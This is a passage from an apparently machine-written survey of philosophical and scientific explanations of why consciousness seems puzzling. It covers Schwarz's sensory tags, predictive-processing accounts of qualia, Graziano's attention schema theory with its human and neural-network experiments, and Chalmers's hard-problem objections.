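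Formally, each possibility the robot considers is a pair (*w*, *i*), where *w* is a way the world might be and *i* is a tag. Schwarz calls propositions about *w* "real" and propositions about *i* "imaginary", by analogy with complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The word "imaginary" also indicates that these propositions don't have to describe anything. The probabilities the robot assigns to them mainly encode how it would revise its other beliefs if a certain signal arrived.

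### Why the tags would seem non-physical

The robot would be certain of *s* because the signal produces that certainty directly, without other evidence. It would also find nothing inside *s*, because a tag has no parts. This helps explain the sense of revelation. Unlike Shlegeris's colour program, which judged that its colours had definite values it couldn't read, Schwarz's robot has no hidden value to ask about. Once it is certain of the tag, it has settled every question it can represent in that dimension.

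The robot would also treat *s* as independent of every physical proposition. Any tag can go with any *w*, so perhaps no amount of physical information would make *s* certain. The robot represents possibilities in which all the physical facts are the same and the tag is different, which goes further than failing to represent its experience as physical, as in Armstrong's headless woman. It might well conclude that physics is incomplete, even if it lived in a completely physical world.

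Several standard problem intuitions follow from this. Mary, the colour scientist, can know exactly which physical state red things cause and still be unsure which tag will come with it. When someone shows her a coloured chip without naming its colour, she becomes certain of the tag but can't tell which physical state she is in. Zombies are conceivable for a similar reason, since the robot can suppose that the complete physical truth holds and any given tag is absent.

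Schwarz also uses the tags to answer an argument that worried the philosopher David Lewis. You can be sure that you are not now skiing in the ordinary way, without hallucinations, because your experience would be completely different. But if experiences are brain states, you have apparently ruled out being in a certain brain state without using any neuroscience. Lewis concluded that physicalists must deny that having an experience lets us rule out having a different one. Schwarz thinks physicalists can accept that it does, because you rule out the tag that goes with the experience of skiing, not the neural description of that experience.

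The account handles the comparison with belief better than most of the robot's earlier mechanisms do. No sensory signal makes the robot certain of a tag for believing that Canberra is in Australia. That belief is in the real part of its model, where evidence can raise or lower its probability, so nothing about it seems both directly given and independent of physics.

People have often discovered that two separate ideas were about the same thing, as they did with lightning and electric charges, so the robot might be able to make the same discovery about *s* and its camera signal. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, Schwarz (2019) considers a system that describes each stimulus in electrochemical terms instead of using tags. He thinks a system that knew enough could do this in principle, but very inefficiently, and that our fairly recent ancestors could not have done it at all.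 If brains use tags for these reasons, a neuroscientist's brain will keep using them even after the neuroscientist has learned what causes them. Experience would then keep seeming separate from brain activity, as it does for many physicalists.

### From raw signals to colours

A camera with a million receptors, each able to distinguish ten kinds of light, has 10^1,000,000 possible signals, too many for any robot to store a separate tag for each. In his later paper, Schwarz therefore supposes that the visual system first compresses the signal into features such as edges, shapes, movements and colours, and that the tags correspond to the output. This also fits experience better, because experience doesn't simply follow the stimulation of the sense organs. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye receives a different picture, and the person usually sees first one and then the other, although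 the light reaching their eyes stays the same.

Schwarz adds that a brain might reuse these features to describe objects. It could represent a leaf as having a colour defined only by its place in the visual system's own scheme, not by anything about pigments. That would save time, because the brain could go almost directly from the visual output to a description of the leaf. It would also explain why the green seems to be on the leaf and not in the viewer.

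The model also addresses an intuition that discussions of zombies usually leave out. We can apparently conceive of a world where everyone's experience runs two hours late, so that people eating breakfast have the experience of being asleep, but this is much odder than a world with different laws of physics. If only brute laws connected experiences to brain states, it would be a lucky coincidence that our experiences match what we are doing. In Schwarz's model, any tag is compatible with almost any scene, so the late world is not contradictory. But tags are useless for perception unless the robot starts out expecting each of them to go with a narrow range of scenes, so it would give the late world a negligible probability. This is a strength of the model, because a theory that explained only why mind and body seem separable would make the oddness harder to understand.

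The weakest step is the one from tags to judgements. Schwarz says that perceivers need no introspective access to imaginary propositions and no words for them. This makes his theory of evidence more plausible, because animals and infants can learn from perception too. But when a philosopher says that pain is not physical, some process must lead from the tag to that verbal judgement. In the later paper, Schwarz imagines that a system with tags learns a language and starts to theorise about its own perception. He thinks it would be "no surprise" if it came to believe in special phenomenal facts. That seems plausible, but it doesn't describe the mechanism that would produce the belief. Schwarz accepts that the system might instead decide that its tags were bookkeeping, and says that it could even write an article arguing against dualism. So he predicts a temptation to believe in non-physical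 properties, which people could resist.

It is also unclear which experiences the model covers. A vivid mental image can seem as hard to explain as a perception, although no signal from the eyes produces it. Perhaps imagination uses the same feature scheme as vision, but the robot should not become certain of a sensory tag just because it imagined something. Schwarz says he has no qualified view on the role of consciousness in the brain, so he offers no rule for predicting which inputs people will find mysterious.

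Schwarz says that the special properties are an illusion, but he doesn't say that pain is. Someone who has burnt a finger and says "I am feeling pain" is in the state for which English speakers use that sentence, so the sentence is true in the ordinary sense. He is willing to call it neither true nor false in a stricter sense, because the tag doesn't represent the physical world as being any particular way.

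### Confident guesses about the world

*Bayesing Qualia* (Clark, Friston and Wilkinson, 2019) also starts from a brain that updates probabilities, but it treats sensory qualities as conclusions instead of inputs. It relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain is a hierarchy of models that constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects itself when it is wrong. Low levels of the hierarchy deal with the raw signals, middle levels with qualities like redness and pain, and high levels with things like snakes and fountains. Redness and pain are latent variables, meaning that the brain never receives them as data but infers them because they help explain the data it does receive.

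Clark and colleagues argue that evolution would lead a brain to hold some of these mid-level conclusions with unusual confidence. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, in *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), summarise the argument with one of its examples, in which an animal that sees a predator's red beak should get out of the way without stopping to ask whether the beak is really red. More sophisticated animals learn that the same mid-level conclusion can have different explanations. What looks like a water fountain could be a fountain of vodka, or a dream. These animals hold the appearance fixed and vary the explanation, and so come to think of the appearance as something separate from the world. According to Clark and colleagues, the animals then represent the appearance as "irreducibly special" and become increasingly puzzled by it.

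Unlike a theory that stops at simple codes for colours, this one is explicitly meant to predict puzzlement. It explains well the familiar thought that my experience could be just as it is even if the world around me were very different. But that is a gap between experience and the outside world, whereas the hard problem concerns a gap between experience and the brain. A person could be certain of seeing red, and unsure whether they were dreaming, without suspecting that seeing red was non-physical. Schwarz's account comes closer to explaining that suspicion, because his tags are independent of propositions about brains as well as those about outside objects such as fountains.

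Confidence can't fully explain why sensory qualities seem irreducible either. Bob is about as sure of his own name as of anything he sees, but his name doesn't seem irreducible to him. A brain also has to infer shapes from raw signals, often with great confidence, yet a tile's squareness seems easier to fit into physics than its colour. This may be because we can also feel and measure a square, while we know red only by sight. If so, how puzzling a quality seems depends on how few connections it has with the rest of the brain's model, as well as on how certain we are of it.

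Accounts also differ on what exists when the brain infers a quality. As Fernando and colleagues present the theory, qualia exist as latent variables in the brain's model, although they are not the raw data that people take them to be. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected qualia altogether. In *It still seems that qualia exist*, he agrees with Place about after-images and adds that no red stripe has to exist anywhere to cause your conviction that you are seeing one. In *Bayesian expectations*, he compares the brain to a drone that has to detect red crosses. The drone needs to judge that a cross is present, and an internal screen would only add weight. Both sides can accept that the brain infers redness and still disagree about whether qualia exist.

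Prediction also doesn't distinguish conscious processes from unconscious ones. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy concludes that predictive processing isn't sufficient for consciousness, because all self-organising systems are supposed to do it, whether they are conscious or not. An account of puzzlement doesn't have to solve that problem, but it still has to identify which inferences puzzle us.

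### The demand for a complete description

Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that Clark, Friston and Wilkinson's account leaves out the role of other people. A brain could infer redness without coining a word for it or wondering whether anyone else sees it the same way. Fernando's group proposes that humans, unlike other animals, evolved a desire for others to understand their inner states. They trace this desire to early human groups, where people had to coordinate their foraging and babies depended on attracting care from several adults. Chimpanzees and other animals can monitor their own knowledge, for example by opting out of a memory test that is too hard, but they don't invent signs to tell others what an experience is like.

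The attempt to share experience is then limited, because no description could reproduce everything that reaches us through the eyes. The paper uses an estimate that the human optic nerve carries about ten million bits per second. Adults read about four words per second, or roughly 190 bits per second if each word has six characters of eight bits. The paper describes this as a difference of two orders of magnitude, but its figures give nearly five, and either difference is large enough to support the conclusion.

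This alone would not make experience mysterious. We can't describe every drop in a waterfall either, but we don't conclude that waterfalls are beyond physics. Fernando and colleagues argue that we hold explanations of experience to an unusual standard. An explanation of a waterfall only has to let us grasp the pattern. But we want an explanation of experience to convey the experience itself, because we want others to understand us completely. No explanation can do that, so we find every one disappointing.

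The idea that we apply a higher standard is the most useful part of the proposal, and it might explain why people keep returning to the problem. The bandwidth argument is less convincing. A plain red wall contains very little information, and a paint code would let someone else reproduce it almost exactly, but the experience of looking at it seems no easier to explain than that of looking at a crowded street. The bandwidth limit better explains why experiences are hard to put into words than why they seem non-physical. The paper also starts from the richness of "raw experience" and says that judging something to be pink is not enough for experiencing it as pink. A topic-neutral explanation would have to replace raw experience with something like the flow of sensory signals, though the bandwidth argument would still hold.

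Schwarz thinks that even a being with no public or private language could be puzzled about consciousness, because the puzzle comes from how perception works. Fernando and colleagues, by contrast, think that people without language do not form ideas such as qualia. They cite the neurologist Oliver Sacks's description of Joseph, a deaf boy who started school at eleven without any language. Joseph could draw and play noughts and crosses, but Sacks found that he had no grasp of what a question was. The case fits their view but is weak evidence for it, because a child who can't ask questions will not ask about consciousness even if his perception already represents colours in the way Schwarz describes.

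## Attention schema theory: awareness as a model of attention

Schwarz and Clark's group mainly try to explain why qualities such as red seem special. But when Bob says "I have an experience of it", he is also claiming to be *aware* of the apple and its redness. Graziano's attention schema theory, from 2011, is about this claim. According to the theory, the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, and this model leads people to believe that they have an inner experience. The theory is the most developed answer in neuroscience, and Graziano and his colleagues have tested parts of it on people and on artificial neural networks.

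### Attention and its control

In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) define attention as a competition between signals. The senses deliver far more information than the brain can process deeply, so signals that represent different things suppress one another. The winning signals have more influence on memory, decisions and movement. The competition begins in the eye's circuitry and continues at every later stage. The signal from a sudden flash can win because it is strong, which psychologists call exogenous attention. In endogenous attention, the brain strengthens the signals that matter for its current goals, as when someone looks for their keys.

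Directing attention in this way is a control problem, like moving an arm. The brain could learn to reach for a cup by trying different muscle forces and repeating the ones that worked, but it does better with a model of the arm's position and of how forces will move it. Neuroscientists call this model the body schema. Someone whose arm is numb and out of sight has only a vague model of it, and has trouble even holding it still. If something pushes the hand closer to the cup and the body schema doesn't register the change, the next reach will go too far and may knock the cup over. A general principle in engineering is that a controller works better with a model of what it controls.

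Attention also moves from place to place, and outside events can divert it. Graziano and Webb conclude that the brain almost certainly has an attention schema, a model that would track attention and predict its effects. This model would be separate from the visual model of the apple, and would include how strongly Bob is attending to the apple and whether he chose to. He could use the same kind of model to predict the behavior of other creatures. For example, if he noticed a lion paying close attention to him on safari, he could predict that it might attack.

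The engineering argument is a good reason to expect some model of attention, but a weaker reason to expect one that Bob can talk about, because a controller can use a model without making it available to speech.

### How the model would lead to a claim of awareness

Graziano and Webb think the attention schema leaves out neurons and competing signals, just as the body schema leaves out muscle attachments, because control doesn't require these details. It would represent only that Bob has some kind of mental hold on the apple, which lets him understand it and act on it. His brain would link this schema to a model of himself, which lets him talk about his body, and a visual model of the apple, which lets him talk about the apple. He also needs the attention schema to say that he is aware of the apple.

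Graziano and Webb compare this with colour, where the brain also replaces a complicated physical process with a simple property. However, the redness in Bob's visual model has edges, a brightness and a definite location. Attention has no edges or brightness, and is located only vaguely inside the head. A model of attention would therefore represent something powerful that has almost no tangible features. If Bob described himself using this model, he would say he has an intangible awareness that can take hold of things.

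Graziano argues that the information in the attention schema causes people to believe and say that they are having an experience. He denies that they become conscious of the schema itself. This distinguishes his view from some versions of higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about it. Graziano accepts that the attention schema is higher-order, because it represents another process in the brain. But in his view, people don't choose to think it, and it doesn't produce an experience.

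Other theorists have combined the attention schema with predictive processing. According to *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, the "special" character of experience in this version also comes from how little detail the model contains.

### Six candidates

If an automatic model leads Bob to claim that he is aware, we still need to know what it is a model of. Graziano listed six candidates in 2024:

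| What the brain is modelling | Graziano's assessment |
|---|---|
| A non-physical feeling | Very unlikely, because neurons would need some way to detect it |
| Nothing | Possible, but evolution is unlikely to build a costly model of something that doesn't exist |
| The integration of information | Possible, but the model has no obvious use |
| The global workspace | Plausible, and useful for guiding behaviour |
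| Attention | A close match to what people say about awareness |
| The brain's deep, selective processing of information | His combined proposal, which covers the previous three |

The third candidate adapts integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness occurs when a system's information is integrated to some degree. In Graziano's version, the brain would detect how integrated its information is and build a simplified model of that integration. Without such a model, integrated information would have nothing to do with consciousness. This version would avoid the conclusion some people draw from the original theory, that everything is slightly conscious. But it isn't clear whether neurons could detect integration, or what a brain would gain from tracking it. Graziano expects supporters of the original theory to reject his version.

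Global workspace theory needs a similar addition to explain how Bob can report his experience of the apple as well as the apple itself. Graziano suggests that the brain models the workspace and broadcasts information from that model, so the workspace contains a simplified description of itself. This model would be useful because information outside the workspace has little influence on behaviour.

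Graziano chooses between the candidates by analogy with the body schema. We know that the body schema represents the body because Bob's reports about his arm are usually right about where it is and roughly right about its shape. Similarly, whatever the brain is modelling when Bob claims to be aware must be able to affect neurons, resemble awareness in outline, and change when people's reports of awareness change. Attention meets all three conditions. As an example of the third, most people concentrating on a basketball in a video are unaware of a person in a gorilla suit walking across the court.

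The combined proposal rests on links between these processes. Attention helps get information into the workspace and binds an object's colour and shape together, which is a kind of integration. Graziano therefore suspects that theories based on attention, the workspace and integration all describe parts of one process. That may well be true, but it makes his theory harder to test, because evidence that the brain models any of the three would support it.

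He also prefers to call consciousness a "caricature" instead of an "illusion". A caricature distorts something real, and it usually has a purpose. Similarly, if you photocopy a picture of a house until it is a blur, the picture still depicts a real house, though the real house is not flat or three inches tall.

Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, tried to reconcile the attention schema with illusionism and with the workspace and higher-order theories. In commentaries on the article in *Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Susan Blackmore, Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish asked why Graziano wouldn't simply call himself an illusionist. Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, replied that nobody calls their arm an illusion just because the brain's model of it is crude. He doesn't mind if other people call the theory illusionist,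 but he thinks the word distracts from the real process that the model represents and from the model's usefulness.

The comparison with the arm is only partly convincing. Bob's arm has the elbow and fingers he says it has, but the attention schema represents attention as intangible, which it isn't. Graziano agrees with illusionists about this, so their dispute is mostly about emphasis.

### When attention and awareness come apart

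If awareness depends on a model of attention, awareness and attention should usually occur together, but not always, because the model can be wrong. A person might then attend to something without being aware of it. The theory predicts that they would have trouble controlling this attention.

Attention can occur without awareness. Graziano and Webb describe experiments on a patient with blindsight, who reported seeing nothing in part of the visual field. The patient still did better on visual tasks there when attending to the right spot. Later experiments found that stimuli too brief or too well hidden for healthy people to notice can also attract their attention.

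There is also evidence that people control attention badly when they aren't aware of what they are attending to. In a 1997 study by the psychologist Peter McCormick, a cue on one side of a screen meant that a target would probably appear on the other side. People could move their attention to the likely side when they noticed the cue, but otherwise it stayed where the cue had been. In 2006, Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe asked people to identify letters while dots moved in the background. The dots disrupted the task most when their motion was too faint to notice. Graziano and Webb can explain this surprising result. On their theory, the brain can't easily withdraw attention from the dots if its model of attention doesn't include the attention on them.

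Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues tested the prediction more precisely in a later series of experiments, reported in *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*. They showed people a ring for 35 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of black rings. Half a second after the first ring appeared, they showed a thin tilted line, and participants had to report as fast as they could which way it leaned. For each participant, the line appeared on one particular side of the first ring 70% of the time, on the other side 15% of the time, and in the same place as the ring the remaining 15%.

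This let Wilterson and colleagues measure both automatic attention and learning. If the ring attracted attention automatically, people would respond faster to lines in the same place. If their brains had learned the rule, people would respond faster to lines on the likely side than on the unlikely side.

| Experiment | People | Saw the ring? | Knew the rule? | Advantage at the ring | Advantage on the likely side |
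|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | Yes | Yes | 7.3 ms | 8.9 ms |
| 2 | 25 | Yes | No | 13.8 ms | 10.4 ms |
| 3 | 27 | No | No | 7.4 ms | 3.8 ms (not significant) |

The second experiment rules out the explanation that people in the third experiment couldn't consciously follow a rule about a ring they couldn't see. People in the second experiment didn't know the rule either, but their attention still followed it. The theory predicts both results, because the brain needs a model of its attention to the ring to move attention from the ring to one side, but it doesn't need a model of attention to the rule.

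The contrast between a significant result and a non-significant one is weak evidence by itself. The advantage on the likely side fell by 6.7 milliseconds between the second and third experiments, but the standard errors of the two results imply an uncertainty of about 5.2 milliseconds in that difference, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size.

In a fourth experiment, 36 people who couldn't see the ring did 600 trials instead of 200. They showed no clear advantage on the likely side in the first 500 trials, which supports the theory, but an advantage of 10.7 milliseconds appeared in the last 100. Wilterson and colleagues suggest that a second, slower kind of learning works without a model. This is plausible, but it makes the theory compatible with either result.

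Later experiments in the series used a visible ring. One tracked people's eyes and found a 9.6-millisecond advantage even on trials where their gaze stayed still, so eye movements didn't cause the effect. The learning also carried over to nearby positions where people had not practised, as one might expect if it used a flexible model.

Other theories could explain much of this evidence too. Graziano and Webb admit that the general pattern seems obvious, since everyone knows it is hard to control your reaction to something you haven't noticed. They reply, fairly, that this common sense doesn't explain anything. But a workspace theorist could explain the pattern by proposing that the brain doesn't broadcast an unseen cue to the systems that direct attention. The experiments support a link between awareness and the control of attention, but they are weaker evidence that awareness is a model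 of attention.

### The temporoparietal junction

Brain imaging offers another kind of evidence. Graziano tentatively places the attention schema around the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, although he says his argument doesn't depend on the location. In imaging studies summarised by Wilterson and colleagues, judging what someone else was aware of or attending to activated areas we use to understand other minds. Studies have also linked many of these areas, especially the temporoparietal junction, to people's reports of their own awareness.

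The same region is linked to the control of attention and to hemispatial neglect, in which patients lose awareness of one side of space. Some of these patients still react to things on that side. For example, they may recognise that a burning house is undesirable without being aware of the flames.

This overlap makes sense if the brain uses similar machinery to model its own attention and other people's. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* describes this idea as part of the theory's original form, in which we use the same machinery to work out what others are aware of and what we are aware of ourselves. But the temporoparietal junction is a hub for many overlapping networks, so activity there during both tasks doesn't show that the same neurons are involved, or that any of them represent attention.

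### Networks with and without a schema

Experimenters can't remove a person's attention schema, but they can build a network with or without one. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small network to play a game in which a ball falls down a grid of 10 by 10 pixels and a paddle has to catch it. Random noise hid the ball by turning each pixel black half the time. The network could see clearly only inside a "spotlight" of three by three pixels that it had to move. Its attention schema was a second grid that showed where the spotlight was but contained no information about the ball. At each of ten steps, the network gained half a point if the spotlight covered the ball and lost half a point if it didn't, so the highest possible tracking score was 5.

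After 150,000 practice games, networks with the second grid scored about 3.5, while those that had practised with the grid blank scored about 0.4. Blanking the grid after a network had learned to use it also made its score fall sharply.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that the blank grid did not deprive the network of information it needed, because the network could in principle have found the spotlight by looking for the patch without noise. But that patch would be hard to find. A random three-by-three square has at most one black pixel about 2% of the time, and the noisy grid contains 64 such squares, so on a typical step roughly one patch of noise would look as clear as the spotlight. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a more powerful network, or more training, might have made the second grid unnecessary.

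The experiment shows that a small network does much better when it receives information about its attention in a convenient form. But Wilterson and Graziano supplied that information themselves, so the result doesn't show that a network, or a brain, would develop an attention schema on its own.

Later work tested transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on social tasks. Attention in a transformer is a set of scores that control how much different parts of the input influence later processing. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained networks to sort photographs, for example into golf balls and garbage trucks. They gave some of the networks an attention schema by also training them to predict their own attention. A "receiver" network then had to distinguish real records of a "sender" network's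 attention from scrambled ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with a schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Sender without a schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Having a schema helped a network recognise another's attention, but it helped much more if the sender had one. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict itself becomes more regular, and so easier for others to predict. An earlier study found that networks became simpler when they learned to predict their own internal activity. However, the networks with schemas also switched off some of their attention scores, which the other networks couldn't do, and this alone may have made their records easier to recognise.

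Farrell and colleagues also paired networks to colour in a picture together, with a penalty when both chose the same pixels. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when only one did and 1.76 when neither did. The schemas made no significant difference to how well networks sorted photographs, so the benefit did not come simply from having a more complex network.

*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) describes a transformer with an extra component that compresses information about the transformer's attention and uses the compressed version to adjust that attention. The paper reports better performance across various datasets, including noisy and unfamiliar ones. The result is promising for engineering, but compression can help networks for many reasons, so the improvement may have little to do with self-modelling.

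### From control to belief

These experiments test whether a model of attention improves control or makes networks better at predicting one another. But Graziano also claims that the model makes people believe they have an intangible experience, and none of the experiments tests this. Participants in the ring experiments said whether they had seen the ring, not whether seeing it seemed non-physical. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that parts of the theory remain untested.

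Wilterson and Graziano imagine what their network might report about its attention if it could speak. If someone asked what exists besides the ball and the paddle, it could say that there is another component, which moves and can change direction, and that rewards are likely when this component covers the ball. They think this resembles how people describe consciousness, and they answer "yes and no" to whether the network is conscious. But the imagined report contains no problem intuition, such as the thought that the component is non-physical or that a complete description of the network's circuits would leave something out.

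Chalmers similarly objects that Graziano's whole theory does little to explain why awareness should seem non-physical. A model of attention that leaves out neurons doesn't thereby represent attention as having none, which is the distinction Armstrong's headless woman illustrates. The body schema leaves out bones and muscles, yet people don't conclude that their arms are non-physical.

Graziano and Webb's comparison with colour suggests a partial answer. The body schema still gives the arm a shape and a position, while the attention schema contains almost nothing that would help Bob recognise attention as a physical process. But beliefs have no shape or brightness either, and people find them far less mysterious. Graziano counts being aware of the thought that 2 + 2 = 4 as an experience like any other, so the attention schema alone can't explain why sensations puzzle us more than thoughts.

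Attention schema theory might do better if combined with the simple codes for sensory qualities, if the strongest intuitions need both a simple relation and a simple quality. Graziano suggests something like this when he says that the felt quality of seeing a hamburger depends on both the visual model and the attention schema.

Graziano's view of animals also implies that the schema can't be the whole explanation. Dennett suggested in his commentary that humans need an attention schema but dogs don't. Graziano replied that most mammals and birds probably have one, because they can direct their attention well. If he is right, a dog can have an attention schema without wondering how its brain produces experience. He thinks humans have added layers of thought and culture to the basic model. Those layers must account for much of our puzzlement, and we learn very little about them from the experiments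 on attention.

Other commentators, including the philosopher David Rosenthal, objected more broadly that Graziano explains why a machine would think and say it is conscious, but not how a brain actually is conscious. Graziano answers by distinguishing the consciousness we have, which he identifies with attention, from the consciousness we say we have, which he identifies with the brain's picture of attention. He says someone could live for years in a house with a picture of it on the wall and never notice that the picture represents the house. Anyone who thinks experience is more than attention will reject his claim that the consciousness we have is attention.

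### Why attention?

The most common complaint in the commentaries was that Graziano had focused too narrowly on attention. Frankish, Metzinger and several others asked why the brain's model should be of attention instead of memory, decision-making or the mind in general. Chalmers similarly thinks the brain is more likely to be simplifying perception or representation in general.

Graziano agrees that the brain models many of its own processes. He compares the attention schema to the spark plugs in an engine, which are essential but only one part. He singles out attention because awareness follows it closely. We can be aware of a memory or a decision, but awareness doesn't come and go with memory or decision-making as it does with attention.

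The need to control attention gives Graziano a further reason to choose it, but a model of perception would be useful too. The robot whose apple rolled behind a box needed a model of perception, even if it could easily control its attention.

Some commentators objected that we are often aware of things at the edge of our vision while we look at something else. Graziano replies that attention can spread to places where the eyes aren't pointing, and that things that receive no attention at all tend to disappear from awareness. This may be correct, but he needs a way to measure attention that doesn't rely on awareness. Otherwise he could answer any counterexample by assuming that a little attention was present.

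Reaction times provide such a measure, so experimenters could look for cases in which people are aware of something without measurably attending to it. Graziano and Webb think such cases would be rare, though they allow that the schema might sometimes represent attention that isn't there. A few cases would therefore count against the theory no more than phantom limbs count against the idea that the body schema represents the body. If they were common, it would be hard to maintain that awareness is a model of attention.

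## The objection that experience itself is left unexplained

Rosenthal's complaint about the attention schema also applies to the robot's simple codes and to Schwarz's tags. Each mechanism might explain why Bob says he has an experience of the apple, but none seems to explain why he has one. Some philosophers think a better mechanism wouldn't help, because experience isn't the sort of thing a mechanism can explain.

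### Structure and function

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
2. Explaining structure and function is not enough to explain why they come with experience.
3. So no physical account can explain experience.

"Function" has the same broad meaning as in the easy problems, and "structure" means arrangement in space and time. A complete neuroscience of Bob would describe where his neurons are, what makes each one fire, and how the firing eventually moves his mouth. MIT's *David Chalmers, ‘The hard problem of consciousness’* (2016), a set of excerpts for students, gives Chalmers's reason for the first step. Physics describes very small things by their structure and how they change. From these facts we can derive only more facts about structure and change, such as how a cell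 divides or how an animal learns.

If so, more exotic physics doesn't help. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose think consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, protein structures inside neurons. Chalmers allowed in Scientific American (1995) that this might explain how the brain makes decisions, or even how mathematicians prove theorems. But we could still ask why these processes should come with experience.

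The third step is about explanation, so it doesn't show that experience is non-physical. To reach that conclusion, Chalmers adds the premise that if no physical account can explain something, it isn't physical. Levine would accept much of the argument but reject this premise, since he thought pain could be the firing of C-fibres even if we never understood why.

### What a complete self-model would leave out

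Suppose neuroscientists know which neurons encode the red of the apple and Bob's awareness of it, why evolution favoured such a self-model, and how it leads Bob to find experience baffling. They could predict every word of a lecture he gave on the hard problem. The critics say the neuroscientists still couldn't explain why he has any experience at all.

One might reply that explaining how the brain represents experience also explains how experience seems, and that there is nothing more to explain. Chalmers thinks arguments of this kind use "represent" in two ways. In the functional sense, Bob's brain represents an apple if it responds to apples and produces suitable behaviour. In the phenomenal sense, Bob represents an apple if he has an experience as if there were an apple in front of him. A theory of self-models explains functional representation, which a system could apparently have without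 any experience. Nobody has explained phenomenal representation by describing what neurons do. "Seems" has the same ambiguity. "It seems to Bob that he is in pain" could mean that he is disposed to judge that he is in pain, or that he feels pain.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word "represent", but it doesn't prove that the phenomenal sense applies to anything. When illusionists say that experience only seems to exist, they mean "seems" in the functional sense. Chalmers replies that a full explanation of what Bob says might remove an outside observer's reason for believing in Bob's experience, but Bob would still have his own reason. That reply depends on whether Bob's reason is still a good one once we know what causes him to believe he has experience.

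### The comparison with life

Dennett asks us to imagine a vitalist, someone who thinks living things contain a special non-physical ingredient. A biologist explains how organisms grow, reproduce and use energy. The vitalist accepts all of this but complains that the biologist still hasn't explained *life*. We would think the vitalist was confused, and Dennett thinks people are confused in the same way when they ask for an explanation of experience in addition to an explanation of the mind's functions. Patricia and Paul Churchland have made similar comparisons with heat and light.

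Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, points out that Dennett had to invent this vitalist. Real vitalists doubted that physics could explain the functions of life, such as reproduction, and once biologists had explained those functions, vitalists had nothing else to ask about. One example Chalmers describes is the philosopher C. D. Broad, a vitalist who also wrote about consciousness. Broad believed that living things needed a non-mechanical explanation. Even so, he thought that "being alive" simply means behaving in certain ways, but he did not think this about being conscious.

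Heat is more complicated because it also feels hot. Physics explains everything about heat except that feeling, which physicists can reasonably leave to others. Chalmers concludes that in each of these comparisons, either nothing seems to be left unexplained or what remains is an experience.

This ​weakens the analogy, though it doesn't refute Dennett's view, for which he has another argument.

Dennett introspects and reports finding only reactions and abilities, such as being moved to tears or overlooking the details of what he sees. He says nothing is left once these functions are subtracted. Chalmers finds other things when he introspects, above all a visual field and emotions that feel a certain way. He also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Without hue there may be no colour, but colour is more than hue because it also has saturation and brightness. Experience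 could likewise depend on functions and still be more than functions.

Dennett also asks for independent evidence that experience exists. Chalmers answers that experience is itself one of the things we observe, not something he posits to explain other observations. He admits that all his arguments assume that it exists. In informal surveys, he says, most people agree that something more than functions needs explaining, even at Tufts, where Dennett taught. The surveys are good evidence that this intuition is common, but not that it is correct, because people with the self-model Graziano describes would give the same answers whether or not it was correct.

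### What brain science explains

Neuroscientists usually explain an ability by finding a mechanism, which means identifying its parts, working out what each does, and showing how together they produce the ability. To explain a memory, for example, they might show which connections between neurons change during learning and how those changes affect later behaviour. Research on consciousness has often started with the more modest aim of finding the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain processes most closely associated with being conscious or with having a particular experience. A typical experiment compares brain activity when people notice a faint stimulus with activity when they miss it.

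In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) review what this work has achieved. In mammals, consciousness depends heavily on the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. The cerebellum matters much less, although it has many more neurons. In one technique that already helps doctors, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the electrical response is. A complex response can be a sign that a brain-injured patient who can't move or speak is still conscious. Integrated information theory inspired this measure, but the results also fit global workspace theory, so a measure can help detect consciousness without showing which theory is right.

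A proposed correlate can also turn out to be wrong. In 1990, the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that consciousness was based on neurons firing together 35 to 75 times per second. They thought this rhythm might bind an object's colour and shape into one representation. Chalmers objected that even if they were right about binding, they hadn't said why binding should come with experience. Cleeremans and colleagues report that there is now substantial evidence against a unique link between consciousness and rhythms of about 40 cycles per second. But Chalmers's objection doesn't depend on the rhythm. He also raises it against global workspace theory, whose best answer is that we experience information because it is widely available in the brain, which leaves unexplained why wide availability should come with experience.

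Cleeremans and colleagues also criticise the search for correlates, calling its earlier, comparatively theory-free form "explanatorily impoverished". They favour experiments that test theories, but those have problems too. By mid-2025, a database held 511 experiments that researchers had interpreted in terms of four leading theories. Taken together, the brain scans implicate most of the cortex in consciousness. When the scans are grouped by the theory they support, each group tends to show activity where that theory predicts it.

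Cleeremans and colleagues also warn that without progress in consciousness science, we might one day understand the brain about as well as we understand current AI systems. We would know at least partly how it works, but not how its mechanisms are connected to experience, or even whether they are. This is close to Chalmers's second step, except that they expect better science to help.

The philosopher John Searle was optimistic for a similar reason. In a passage in *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, he describes three stages of research. Scientists first find a correlation between brain activity and consciousness. They then test whether it is causal by checking whether producing the brain activity makes an unconscious person conscious and stopping it makes a conscious person unconscious. Finally, they look for a theory of why the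 brain activity has these effects. Searle thought we were a long way from the third stage, which is where Chalmers thinks physical explanation will fail.

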